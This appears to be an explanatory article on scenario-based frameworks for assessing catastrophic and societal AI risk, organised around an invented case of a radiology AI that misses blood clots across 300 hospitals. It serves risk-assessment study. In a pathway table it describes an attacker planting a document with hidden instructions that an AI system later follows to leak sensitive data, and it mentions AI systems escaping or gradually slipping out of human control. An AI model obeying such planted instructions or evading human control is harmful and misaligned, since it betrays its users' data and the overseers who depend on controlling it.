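# Scenario-based qualitative frameworks for assessing catastrophic and societal AI risk

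## What a scenario-based risk assessment is

A scenario-based risk assessment is a way of judging how dangerous an AI system is. Assessors write down specific ways the system could lead to serious harm, then grade each one for how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. They grade mostly by expert judgement, helped by tests of the system and records of past incidents where these exist. AI developers, governments and independent researchers have published frameworks for these assessments, which contain some mix of instructions, grading scales and worked examples.

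Scenario-based assessments rely on judgement because data are scarce. An insurer can estimate how often houses burn down by counting past fires. An assessor who has to say whether an AI system might help someone build a biological weapon, or might slowly make medical care worse across a country, has no such record, because the harm has never happened and the system may be a few months old. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that analysts would ideally test every step of a scenario under conditions close to real use, or estimate it from past incidents. But the incident data are missing, and nobody can build test environments that realistic. Developers also have a poor understanding of their own systems. They make a modern AI model by fitting an enormous number of adjustable values to data rather than designing it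 part by part, so they have no blueprint from which to predict how it will fail. An assessor can still describe how the harm might come about and reason about that description.

### A case, and the terms it needs

Suppose that 300 hospitals use the same AI system to read chest scans. The system reads them well on average, but it tends to miss blood clots in the lungs of older women, and it does so at every hospital. Ordinarily, a second doctor catches some of what the first one overlooked, but here the second opinion often comes from the same system.

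The case is invented, but *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) outlines one much like it, in which biased diagnoses spread as healthcare providers adopt similar models and medical practice comes to rely on them. The paper sets out PRA for AI, the most fully documented framework of its kind, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA).

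A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a capability, a flaw or a form of access. In the hospitals, it is the system's blind spot. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the difference between a hazard and a risk with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it but poses a great risk in a rowboat and a small one aboard the *Queen Elizabeth*. Similarly, the blind spot poses a small risk in a hospital where a radiologist rereads every scan and a larger one where nobody does.

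A *threat model* describes who or what could cause harm with or through the AI system, by what means and under what conditions. In the hospital case, where no one intends harm, the threat model consists of a flawed product, many hospitals that bought it, and doctors who have got out of the habit of checking it.

The *risk pathway* is the causal chain from a property of the system to a harm. For example, the system misreads a scan, the doctor accepts the reading, the clot goes untreated and the patient dies. In a second, more important branch, every hospital makes the same mistake, so none looks worse than its neighbours and the error can continue for months before anyone investigates.

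A *scenario* is one concrete pathway to harm, written so that an assessor can grade it. "AI could harm patients" is too vague to grade. An assessor can grade "The flaw goes unnoticed for a year at most of the 300 hospitals, and 60 patients die whom a correct reading would have saved" if they also write down the steps in between. Touzet and colleagues want a scenario to name the hazard, the conditions that must hold beforehand, the intermediate events in causal order, the points at which a safeguard might work or fail, and the final harm.

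*Severity* is how bad that final harm is, in deaths, money or some other measure. *Likelihood* is the probability that the harm occurs within a stated period. Without the period, the likelihood grade means little, because a flaw that probably won't cause great damage this year may well do so within ten years. Assessors who use PRA for AI therefore set a time frame at the start, such as one year or five.

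### Risk as a list of scenarios

These terms fit together in a definition that Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, two American risk analysts, published in the first issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. To ask about a risk, they argued, is to ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer to the first question is a scenario, *s*. It comes with a probability, *p*, and a measure of damage, *x*. The three make a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

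R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

An assessor of the hospital system might produce this list for the next five years. The numbers are made up. The last column is the running total of the probabilities, starting from the bottom row.

| Scenario | Probability | Deaths | Probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit finds the flaw within weeks | 10% | 5 | 10.55% |
| The flaw goes unnoticed for a year | 0.5% | 60 | 0.55% |
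| Hospitals stop second readings altogether and rival products copy the flaw | 0.05% | 2,000 | 0.05% |

People often define risk as probability times consequence. On that definition, the three lines of the hospital list come to 0.5, 0.3 and 1.0 deaths, or 1.8 in all. Kaplan and Garrick call the definition misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap. The hospital list supports their view, since 1.8 deaths sounds minor even though more than half of that figure comes from a scenario in which 2,000 people die. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to speak of probability *and* consequence, and to keep the list. Plotting its last column against the number of deaths gives what they call a risk curve, which shows the chance of exceeding each level of damage.

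The definition has an obvious weakness, which some critics had already pointed out after a large American study of reactor safety in the 1970s. They objected that the list of possible accidents is infinite, that any analysis is finite, and that the scenarios to worry about are those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and added a category called "other" to the list, with its own probability. They noted that one piece of evidence about this category is always available, which is that nothing in it has happened yet. That evidence is useful for reactors with years of operation behind them, but much less useful for an AI system released last month.

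The other worry is where the *p* comes from when there is nothing to count. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, which they use to mean a degree of confidence that frequency only serves to calibrate. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have that a blindfolded draw from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 will give 632 or lower. Someone can hold the same confidence about an event that will happen once or never, so they concluded that a lack of data is a reason to use probability. This makes a risk depend on what the observer knows. Before a man in Los Angeles found out that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox, he would have said that reaching into it was no risk. Two assessors with different knowledge of a hospital system can likewise reason properly and still disagree.

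### Words, bands and numbers

Qualitative assessments express the likelihood and damage of each scenario in words, semi-quantitative assessments in bands, and quantitative assessments in numbers. All three start with the scenarios. Paté-Cornell (2025) likewise observes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that qualitative and quantitative work both start by identifying ways to fail and differ in what they do next.

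A qualitative assessor might call the scenario in which 60 patients die "unlikely but grave" and give reasons. A semi-quantitative assessor picks from ordered levels with numerical bounds, and might put the likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 and the damage between 20 and 700 deaths. A quantitative assessor would try to estimate the number of scans, the rate of missed clots and the share of readings that doctors check, then use these to calculate a probability, such as 0.5%, and a margin of error around the 60 deaths. The British government's National Risk Register, which covers threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks, is a semi-quantitative example from outside AI. It places each threat on a *risk matrix*, a table with categories of impact along one side and likelihood along the other.

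The distinction between qualitative and quantitative assessment is less sharp than the labels suggest. Touzet and colleagues favour quantitative methods but concede that quantifying a risk always takes some judgement. A probability that an expert supplies from intuition is still a guess. Qualitative assessments also have weaknesses. One, according to Paté-Cornell, is that they tend to overlook how one failure makes another more likely, and that dependence accounts for most of the danger in the hospital scenario.

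PRA for AI adapts probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which was originally a calculation. To assess a power grid, for example, analysts break it down into components such as generators, transformers and breakers, find or model the failure rate of each, and combine the rates mathematically. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this does not work for AI, because a neural network cannot be broken down into components with known failure rates, its behaviour shifts with every new release, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. They instead have assessors write out scenarios and give each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, most of which span a factor of ten. The assessors must record their evidence and assumptions next to every grade.

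Wisakanto and colleagues promise "quantified absolute risk estimates" in their abstract, but when describing the procedure they call the estimates semi-quantitative, which is more accurate. The "probabilistic" in the name is still defensible if probability means a measure of confidence, as it did for Kaplan and Garrick. Most of the figures are based on somebody's judgement of a written scenario rather than on failure rates, which makes PRA for AI a close relative of the qualitative frameworks.

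### Where the method comes from

AI assessors took most of this from older fields. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers developed it in detail in the 1970s. In Paté-Cornell's account, they analysed a power plant by starting with an initiating event such as a burst pipe, tracing the possible sequences of events and the state each would leave the plant in, and then working out how much radioactive material would escape, where the weather would carry it and who lived there. They lacked data for some novel parts, so they drew on experience with the reactors in US Navy submarines. Threat modelling came from computer security, where defenders imagine an attacker and trace how that attacker might get in. The term still causes confusion. Touzet and colleagues mostly keep it for cases with an adversary, and Chin (2025), in *Dimensional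 Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers "risk pathways" because many AI harms have no attacker behind them, whereas Wisakanto and colleagues use "threat model" for accidents too. Military strategists and companies such as Shell developed scenario planning in the decades after the Second World War. Planners write out several different futures without claiming to forecast any of them. AI assessors using PRA draw on scenario planning when they look for hazards that no one has yet recorded.

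### Catastrophic and societal risk

Chin uses "catastrophic" for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global political order, and reserves "existential" for the subset of risks that threaten humanity's long-term potential. Chin's model of an attack with a biological or chemical weapon has the typical structure of a hazard, an event and a consequence. The hazard is an AI model that has the knowledge to help with the attack, the event is the release of the agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

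Societal risk more often builds up slowly and spreads across many people and institutions. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of AI-generated misinformation that erodes trust in institutions until a society gets worse at making decisions together. They warn that such harms may be harder to detect and address than a direct attack.

A catastrophe can also develop slowly. Chin's list of six catastrophic risks includes both a sudden and a gradual loss of human control over AI. The distinction between sudden and slow harms is useful mainly because slow harms are hard to fit into a triplet. An assessor can ask how likely it is that a weapon will be released, since that is a single event. But the hospital system will probably miss somebody's clot this week, so asking how likely harm is has a trivial answer. The assessor has to ask instead how likely it is that deaths will exceed some level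 within some period. Deaths may also be the wrong measure, or only part of the right one, if the greatest damage is to older women's trust in their doctors.

Developers have so far paid more attention to the sudden kind. According to Chin, the capability tests at leading AI companies typically cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. An assessor who relied only on those tests could miss the hospital case.

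### The main frameworks

The frameworks differ in their intended users and in what they produce. Besides the works above, they include frontier safety frameworks and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In frontier safety frameworks, AI developers set out the severe risks they assess and what they do at given thresholds. Signatories to the Code commit to modelling certain risks.

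| Framework | Who made it | For whom | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA for AI | Wisakanto and colleagues, at CARMA | AI developers, evaluators and regulators | A report card of risk levels, a count of scenarios by severity and likelihood, and a log of the scenarios with the reasons for each grade |
| Risk pathway models | Chin | People who manage catastrophic AI risks, at developers and beyond | A profile of each of six risks on seven dimensions, and a flowchart from hazard to harm |
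| Quantitative risk modelling | Touzet and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI | Developers who would build the models and regulators who would use the results | Scenarios with estimated probabilities and amounts of harm, for comparison with a limit on tolerable risk |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Individual AI developers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | The developers' own decisions about training and release | A judgement on whether a model has reached a given threshold |
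| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Published by the European Commission | Companies that provide general-purpose AI models | A documented analysis of a model's systemic risks |
| National Risk Register | The UK government | Emergency planning in the UK | A risk matrix that sets very different threats side by side |

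## Finding hazards and tracing them to harm

Assessors can grade only scenarios that somebody has thought of. Critics raised this problem about reactor safety in the 1970s, and it is worse for a general-purpose AI system, which people can use in ways its developer never imagined. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way such a system might cause harm, and that assessors must either study a few threats closely or cover many roughly. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they built PRA for AI to cover many threats.

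Brainstorming alone is unlikely to give that coverage. An assessor who brainstorms will probably start with bioweapons and hackers, because AI companies already test for those risks. In PRA for AI, the assessor instead goes through a list of the system's properties, asks what harm each could lead to, and writes out the steps from the property to the harm.

### A list of places to look

The list has four categories. *Capabilities* are what the system can do, such as reason or plan. *Domain knowledge* is what it knows about subjects that could help someone cause harm. *Affordances* are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access. *Impact domains* are the parts of the world that end up harmed. Wisakanto and colleagues call each item an "aspect" of the system. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, a page on the project's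 website, lists 61 aspects in ten groups.

| Category | Groups | Aspects | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Reasoning, agency, general knowledge structure, environment interaction, richness of engagement | 32 | The system reads most scans well and misses clots in older women |
| Domain knowledge | High-risk knowledge domains | 5 | What it has learned about lungs and blood clots |
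| Affordances | Operational affordances | 6 | One product runs in 300 hospitals |
| Impact domains | Individual, societal, biosphere | 18 | Patients' bodies, and older women's trust in their doctors |

From top to bottom, the five levels are categories, groups, aspects, clusters of related hazards, and single hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues give examples for the last two, but assessors have to add hazards that suit their own system. They can adapt a catalogue from another field. For example, MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, has an entry on phishing, which an assessor could turn into "the AI writes deceptive emails tailored to each victim" and file under knowledge of psychology. They can also search collections of AI risks such as *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,725 risks extracted from 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks.

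The list should help most with risks that somebody already understands but the assessors have overlooked. The hospital flaw could easily be one, since a statistician might well expect a medical AI system to do worse on patients who were rare in its training data, while the product's assessors never think to check. The list should also prompt assessors to look at gaps they know about, such as what a more capable version would do. It offers much less help with a danger nobody has imagined.

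The categories overlap on purpose. An assessor could find the hospital flaw by considering the system's image reading, the scale of its use or patients' health, so someone who misses it in one category may still find it in another. But the list is weighted towards capabilities, which make up more than half of the aspects. Eight aspects concern reasoning alone, while only six cover how people release, access and scale up the system. Those six are at least as relevant to the hospital case as reasoning is.

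Assessors still have to choose which threats to develop under each aspect. They pick those that look most severe at first sight, using the literature and well-known threat models. This brings back some of the bias towards familiar risks that the list is meant to counteract. Wisakanto and colleagues also set no rule for when to stop looking, so assessors decide when they have covered an aspect well enough and write down why.

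Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, offer a shorter scheme. Their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) analyses a risk by its deployment environment, its threat source and the capability that enables it. In the hospital case, these would be wards where nobody rereads scans, the product's own errors, and its ability to read scans well enough for doctors to rely on it. Three factors are far easier to work through than 61 aspects, and they include the setting from the start. But they help more with describing a risk than with finding one. The laboratory later tested seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion, but none resembled a shared error in medical care.

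### Questions to ask about each aspect

After picking an aspect, the assessor carries out a *bottleneck analysis*. They suppose that the aspect reaches the highest level plausible for the system while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. The aim is to find thresholds at which an increase in that aspect leads to a different kind of harm.

Scale is a good aspect to try this on in the hospital case. When one hospital uses the system, the blind spot harms a few patients, and other hospitals' results may eventually expose it. When 300 hospitals use the same system, they can all make the same mistake. Testing the software would not reveal this difference, because the software is the same in both cases. Changing the system's accuracy gives a less obvious answer. A system that reads scans better on average might be more dangerous for the group it reads badly, because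 doctors would have more reason to stop checking its readings.

Assessors can judge what level is plausible by consulting tables that describe nine levels of each capability. The table for how well a system models the world starts with no meaningful ability, and its middle levels cover things an assessor could test, such as reasoning about hypothetical situations. At level eight, the system extends its model into "transcendent or alternate planes of existence", which is hard to tie to any test result. The procedure is also less clear when the aspect is an impact domain. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a society's ability to work out what is true, and want assessors to consider how a system at its most capable could exploit weaknesses there. Assessors then have to raise the system's assumed abilities as well as look at society's weaknesses, which makes it hard to tell which of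 the two is the bottleneck.

The next question is whether harm would come from the system succeeding or failing. A *competence-based hazard* arises when the system is good at something people don't want, such as planning a cyberattack. An *incompetence-based hazard* arises when it is bad at something they do want. Ordinary tests of accuracy, robustness and fairness are better suited to finding failures than harmful successes, because a system can meet its specification exactly and still cause damage that nobody thought to rule out.

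Wisakanto and colleagues expect AI systems' competence to cause larger harms than their incompetence. They offer no data for this. It is plausible for weapons or for systems that escape human control, but less obviously so for a product on which a whole health service depends. They also point out that a system can be excellent at some things and poor at others, and that this mixture is often dangerous. In the hospitals, the system missed clots because it was bad at detecting them, but doctors stopped looking for them because it was so good at everything else.

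Assessors can then look for interactions between aspects, although only some versions of the assessment include this step. Two aspects together may open a pathway that neither opens alone, make an existing risk larger, or change its nature. The assessor works through a matrix of aspects and writes a new scenario for each combination that seems to matter. Sixty-one aspects make 1,830 pairs and 35,990 sets of three, and even the ten groups make 45 pairs. For sets of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues therefore suggest relying on threats that people have already catalogued or imagined. In their example, a system with logical reasoning, detailed cybersecurity knowledge and privileged network access can plan an attack that would be impossible if it lacked any of the three.

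### From an aspect to a harm

An assessor who has found a hazard still has to explain how it would hurt anyone. In PRA for AI, a risk pathway has six elements. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate them with an attacker who slips a false document into the library that an AI system searches before answering questions. The table shows their example beside the hospital case.

| Element | The planted document | The hospitals |
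|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | The system can add outside documents to its library | The system reads chest scans |
| Hazard close to the source | An attacker can plant a document with hidden instructions | It misses clots in older women |
| Intermediate steps | The system processes and stores the document | Doctors accept the reading, and the second opinion comes from the same system |
| Propagation operators | The system later retrieves the document during ordinary work and follows the instructions | Skew, accumulation, correlation and entrainment |
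| Hazard close to the harm | It forwards sensitive data to an outsider | Clots go untreated in many hospitals and no hospital stands out |
| Terminal aspect | Individuals' privacy and security | Patients' bodies |

Harm, such as a breach of confidentiality or a death, occurs when the pathway is complete. The last hazard before the harm does not always lead to the worst outcome, since a patient can survive an untreated clot.

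Assessors can build a pathway from either end. In *forward chaining*, they start with the system and ask what could happen next, often using an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. A hospital assessor would start with the missed clot, and the tree would branch on whether a doctor rereads the scan. If no doctor does, the patient may return with worse symptoms and have another scan, which the same system may also misread.

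In *backward chaining*, assessors start with the harm and work out what it would require, often with a fault tree, which breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Suppose that 2,000 older women have died of untreated clots. That would require many hospitals to have made the same mistake, second readings to have stopped, and nobody to have been comparing death rates by age and sex across the country. An assessor who works forwards from the software might never notice the last condition, because it has nothing to do with the software. Yet a national comparison of death rates might be the cheapest safeguard available. Working backwards also reveals other ways the same harm could happen, such as through rival products that learned from the same biased scans.

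PRA for AI's introduction to its method, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, says that the full path from the AI system to the harm is often uncertain or unknowable. It advises assessors to study the hazards near each end and to reason about the middle with whatever general mechanisms they have. A scenario can therefore describe the AI system and the deaths in detail while offering little more than a guess about how one leads to the other.

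### How a small error spreads

Those general mechanisms are called *propagation operators*, and each is a named way a risk can spread, grow or change from one step to the next. Wisakanto and colleagues define 26 of them in seven categories. They use four, called skew, accrual, correlation and entrainment, to sketch a case of biased diagnoses. In the case of the 300 hospitals, these four account for most of the danger. The figures that follow are made up, like the rest of the case.

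*Skew* means that a system's errors fall mainly on one group. High overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose 2 in every 100 scans show a clot in an older woman. A system that missed half of those clots but made no other mistakes would still read 99% of all scans correctly.

In their healthcare example, Wisakanto and colleagues use *accrual* partly for small harms that add up to a large one, but in their table of operators they call that *accumulation*. There, they use accrual for a dangerous event that is unlikely in the short term but becomes likely over a longer one. Both operators apply to the hospitals. Sixty deaths a year across 300 hospitals is about one death per hospital every five years, too few for any doctor to notice a pattern, so the harms can accumulate for a long time. Accrual applies to the rarer disaster in which hospitals drop second readings altogether. If the chance of that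 is 1% each year, and the years are independent, the chance over ten years is nearly 10%.

*Correlation* covers harm that appears when many decisions go wrong in the same way, which tests of a single decision miss. Suppose the system misses 20% of clots in older women, and a second doctor, working independently, would overlook 20% of the clots that the system missed. Together they miss 4%. If the second opinion instead comes from the same system and repeats its errors, the two opinions together miss 20%. A hospital would not detect this increase by counting second opinions, because their number stays the same.

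*Entrainment* means that using a system creates pressure to keep using it. Doctors who rarely read scans get worse at reading them, and hospitals hire fewer radiologists because the system does the work. By the time someone discovers the flaw, switching the system off may leave nobody to take over. Entrainment also undermines the calculation for accrual, because the chance that hospitals drop second readings would rise each year as they came to depend on the system.

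Assessors can also use operators to generate new scenarios from old ones. One operator, *realignment*, covers cases where an attempt to correct a system introduces a new fault. The hospital assessor might ask whether an update that helps older women would make the system worse at reading younger men's scans. Another, *allocation*, concerns how a system distributes resources. If the hospitals let the system decide which scans a doctor sees first, the scans of older women with clots could end up at the back of the queue.

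That makes the operators useful prompts, but it is less clear that they explain anything. Six of the 26, such as "social effect" and "political effect", name the part of life that is harmed but not how the harm reaches it. None of the definitions includes a way to calculate how much a risk grows. Wisakanto and colleagues say that assessors could sometimes use a validated model, but that for societal steps they will mostly rely on structured expert judgement. An assessor who writes "entrainment" between two steps has identified the type of problem but still has to find out, for example, how fast radiologists lose their skills.

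### Harms with no first event

PRA for AI keeps the idea of an initiating event from reactor analysis, where it might be a burst pipe. For AI, it might be a hostile user getting round a system's safeguards or a sudden jump in capability, and assessors have to name one in each scenario they write. They would struggle to pick one for the hospital case. They could choose the day the first hospital bought the system or the day the last radiologist stopped rereading scans, but nothing went wrong on either day.

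The last event is just as hard to find. Deaths continue until someone steps in, and the loss of trust may continue after that. There is also a loop in the middle, where doctors who rely on the system lose practice and then rely on it more. A chain or a tree runs in one direction, so it has no natural way to represent a step that feeds back into its own cause.

PRA for AI usually handles slow change by treating a threshold as an event. Wisakanto and colleagues allow a link in the chain to be the point at which something crosses a critical level. For example, an assessor could write "fewer than one in ten scans gets a second reading by 2029" and then ask what happens after that. This lets assessors grade a slow change, but they have to choose the threshold and may overlook harm done before it is reached. They can also give one scenario several grades, for outcomes of different sizes.

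Wisakanto and colleagues hope that assessors will eventually replace single chains with networks, in which many pathways share steps and influence one another. They especially favor Bayesian networks, which link events by conditional probabilities. These would show how one flawed product could contribute to several harms at once, but like a chain, a standard Bayesian network cannot contain a loop. To model the doctors' loss of skill, an assessor would have to draw one copy of the network for each year and connect the copies, which would require far more probabilities than anyone is likely to have.

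Chin tries to identify such cases early by describing each risk on seven dimensions before drawing its pathway. These are whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes from competence or failure, whether humans or AI systems cause it, whether one agent or several are involved, whether causes lead linearly to effects, whether the harm reaches outsiders, and whether it arises directly or from an earlier effect. Chin's profile of weapons risks is intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear, internalised and first-order. The hospital profile would differ on nearly all seven dimensions. It is unintentional, involves both people and AI, contains a feedback loop, and includes second-order harm if patients stop seeing the doctor because they no longer trust the diagnosis.

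An assessor can quickly see from the profile that a method designed for weapons may not suit hospitals, but the profile isn't always easy to fill in. "Internalised" means that the consequences fall mostly on those directly involved in the activity, which doesn't seem to describe an attack that kills many bystanders. It is also unclear how to classify one product installed 300 times on the dimension that counts agents.

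For risks with loops and cascades, Chin recommends *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), a method from safety engineering. Analysts draw who controls what and what information each controller gets back, rather than looking for the first thing to fail. They then consider four ways each control action could go wrong. Someone might fail to take it when it is needed, take it when it is harmful, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

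This suits the hospitals well. The head of radiology decides how many scans get a second reading based on how often the two readings disagree. As the same system comes to provide both readings, disagreements fall, so the head of radiology cuts second readings further. Nothing has broken, and everyone has acted sensibly on the information they had. The danger lies in the feedback, because the disagreement rate is meant to check the system but now depends on that system for both readings.

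Simon Mylius (2025) applied the method to AI in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. He took a published sketch of a safety argument for an AI agent working inside an AI company, listed the control actions that could be unsafe, and traced how some of them might come about. He concluded that STPA can reveal causes that a less structured analysis may miss. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one analyst working on one hypothetical case. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities, so anyone who needs a likelihood grade must use another method to get it.

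An older alternative is to tell a story. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale AI risks by who is accountable for them and illustrates the types with short fictional accounts. In one, employers use an algorithm to predict whether applicants will be arrested. People it rejects can't find work, some of them turn to crime, and the predictions come true. The story is easy to follow, even though it involves a feedback loop and nobody in it intends harm. But it would be hard to grade, because it omits how many employers use the algorithm, how many people lose work and over what period. Assessors might do best to start with a story like this and then break it into steps.

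### What people miss when they have a list

The case for PRA for AI is that a systematic list leads assessors to hazards they would otherwise miss. But a list can also cause them to miss hazards, by making an incomplete search seem complete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this effect in *Fault Trees*.

They showed one group of people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had six main branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". Other groups saw versions with three of the main branches removed. Each group estimated what share of failures each branch would cause. The missing causes still existed, so the groups with shorter trees should have counted them under "all other problems". Each expected share below is the first group's estimate for "all other problems" plus its estimates for the missing branches.

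| Branches removed | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

People moved less than a third of the missing failures to where they belonged and spread most of the rest over the branches they could see. Professional mechanics also largely overlooked what was missing. In a related experiment, people gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two branches.

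Unlike these volunteers, AI assessors can add to the list and work for longer, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that they work in teams. But the mechanics knew cars far better than anyone knows a new AI system, and they still made the same mistake. The effect of splitting a branch is also a concern, because PRA for AI splits capabilities into 32 aspects and affordances into six. This may lead assessors to give more weight to a system's reasoning than to the way hospitals use it. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category is meant to cover forgotten accidents, but if assessors behave as the volunteers did with the cars, they will give it much too small a probability.

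Wisakanto and colleagues warn that ready-made categories and examples may anchor assessors and keep them from considering unconventional risks, and they say that no current method can fully deal with risks nobody has foreseen. But their paper doesn't test the coverage they claim. A simple test would be to delete part of the taxonomy, as the psychologists did with the fault tree, and see whether assessors still found the hazards that belonged there.

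Another remedy is to get suggestions from outside the list. Wisakanto and colleagues encourage assessors to ask language models for hazards, provided that a person selects from the results. Buçinca and colleagues (2023) studied this approach with *AHA!*, a tool that describes how an AI system might misbehave towards a particular person and then collects examples of the harm that could follow. They gathered 4,113 examples for five uses of AI, some from online workers and some from a language model. The two sources together gave a more diverse set than either did alone. This supports using a model alongside people, though it doesn't show that the combined set was complete. Language models are also trained on much of the same literature that assessors read, so if that literature concentrates on weapons and hackers, the models' suggestions may too.

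## Severity scales, likelihood bands and example harms

The hospital assessors have now written down their scenarios, including the worst one, in which 2,000 people die. To compare that scenario with, for example, a cyberattack that used a different AI system, assessors have to express both in the same terms. PRA for AI provides severity and likelihood scales for this purpose.

### Six levels of severity

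Wisakanto and colleagues define each severity level by the minimum harm that qualifies. The table shows the three kinds of harm that have numerical bounds, from the July 2025 version of the paper.

| Level | Deaths | Damage | People out of work for a year or more | Comparable events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | A plane crash |
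| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | The Iraq War, Brexit |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people can't earn enough to live | A third world war |

The worst hospital scenario, with 2,000 deaths, belongs at level 3. That level covers any toll from 700 to just under 40,000, so the grade would be the same even if the assessors had overestimated the deaths almost threefold or underestimated them nearly twentyfold. The scenario with 60 deaths belongs at level 2 and the one with five at level 1.

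The grade also depends on the time frame. If the flaw killed 60 people every year, it would be level 2 when assessed over five years (300 deaths) and level 3 when assessed over twelve (720 deaths).

The bounds on deaths come from a formula. It starts with 21, the eighth number in the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. For each further level, it multiplies the running total by the next Fibonacci number:

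Upper end of level n = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7)

| Level | Calculation | Upper end, in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 2 | 21 × 34 | 714 |
| 3 | 714 × 55 | 39,270 |
| 4 | 39,270 × 89 | 3,495,030 |
| 5 | 3,495,030 × 144 | 503,284,320 |

These results are the boundaries between levels. The first, 21, separates level 1 from level 2 and appears in the severity table rounded to 20 deaths. Reading it as the start of level 1 would place every scenario one level too low. The formula's sixth result is about 117 billion deaths, some fourteen times the number of people alive, so level 6 has no practical upper limit.

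Wisakanto and colleagues chose a sequence that grows this fast because harm from AI can cascade from a local incident to a global disaster, and they chose its starting point to give the levels practical sizes. The formula is therefore a convenient way to set boundaries between levels and isn't evidence of how large AI disasters tend to be. It also makes the levels wider towards the top. The largest toll at level 2 is about 34 times the smallest, but at level 5 it is 144 times, so a disaster that kills 4 million people gets the same grade as one that kills 400 million. That seems tolerable if the grade is only used to tell a developer to stop, but not if someone has to choose which of the two disasters to spend money preventing.

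Two of the bounds look like misprints, though Wisakanto and colleagues don't discuss them. The damage comes to $10 million per death at levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 but only $1 million at level 4, which suggests that $40 billion should be $400 billion. The table also lists Hurricane Katrina at level 3, although it did well over $100 billion of damage, which the printed bound would put at level 4.

The other probable misprint is the 15,000 people out of work at level 5, which is fewer than at level 3. The lower levels all have roughly 300 people out of work per death, and that ratio would give about a billion at level 5. An assessor who used the printed figure would rate the closure of a few large factories as severe as the Second World War. The $400 trillion at level 6 also breaks the pattern, but perhaps on purpose, because $10 million per death would come to $5,000 trillion, or about forty years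 of the world's economic output.

### What the example harms are for

A list of bounds doesn't tell an assessor what sort of AI failure could reach them. PRA for AI therefore includes illustrative harm examples, which Wisakanto and colleagues call "plausible qualifiers". For each group of capabilities, knowledge or affordances, they write examples at all six levels, both for harms from competence and for harms from incompetence. These are the lowest and highest examples for reasoning, in shortened form:

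| | Level 1 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The system combines knowledge from different fields into a new scam, which someone uses a handful of times to steal about $20 million | The system plans far ahead, adapts as it goes, and creates and uses new weapons of mass destruction |
| Incompetence | The system gets stuck on a mediocre solution, and people rely too much on its outdated or flawed reasoning | Leaders consult the system on geopolitical strategy, and its blind spots lead society into a preventable catastrophe |

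The examples prompt assessors to think of new scenarios. Someone who has thought only about what a clever system could do, for instance, will find a row about what a faulty one could do. The examples are also ranked, so an assessor can compare a scenario with those above and below it and ask what would have to change for it to move up or down.

Example harms are less useful when they omit the size of the harm. An assessor can compare other harms with the $20 million scam, but the incompetence example at level 1 has no number. That example also fits the hospital case almost perfectly, because doctors there rely too much on a system's flawed readings, yet the hospital case can kill 2,000 people. In one level 2 example, the system's misjudgements lead to "additional tragic harms", with no indication of how severe a "tragic" harm is.

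Examples can anchor an assessor. Someone who looks for the most similar example might put the hospital flaw at level 1 and never consider level 3, where the incompetence example involves mismanaging a financial market or a nuclear plant. PRA for AI makes this more likely because assessors consult the examples while writing their scenarios, before they grade them. They would do better to estimate the deaths and damage first, then use the examples as a check.

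### Nine levels of likelihood

The likelihood scale goes from level 8, for events with at least a 1 in 10 chance, down to level 0, for events that are impossible or nearly so. Each level has two reference examples, many of them from games of chance. The assessor compares their confidence with a draw with known odds, as with Kaplan and Garrick's basket of coupons.

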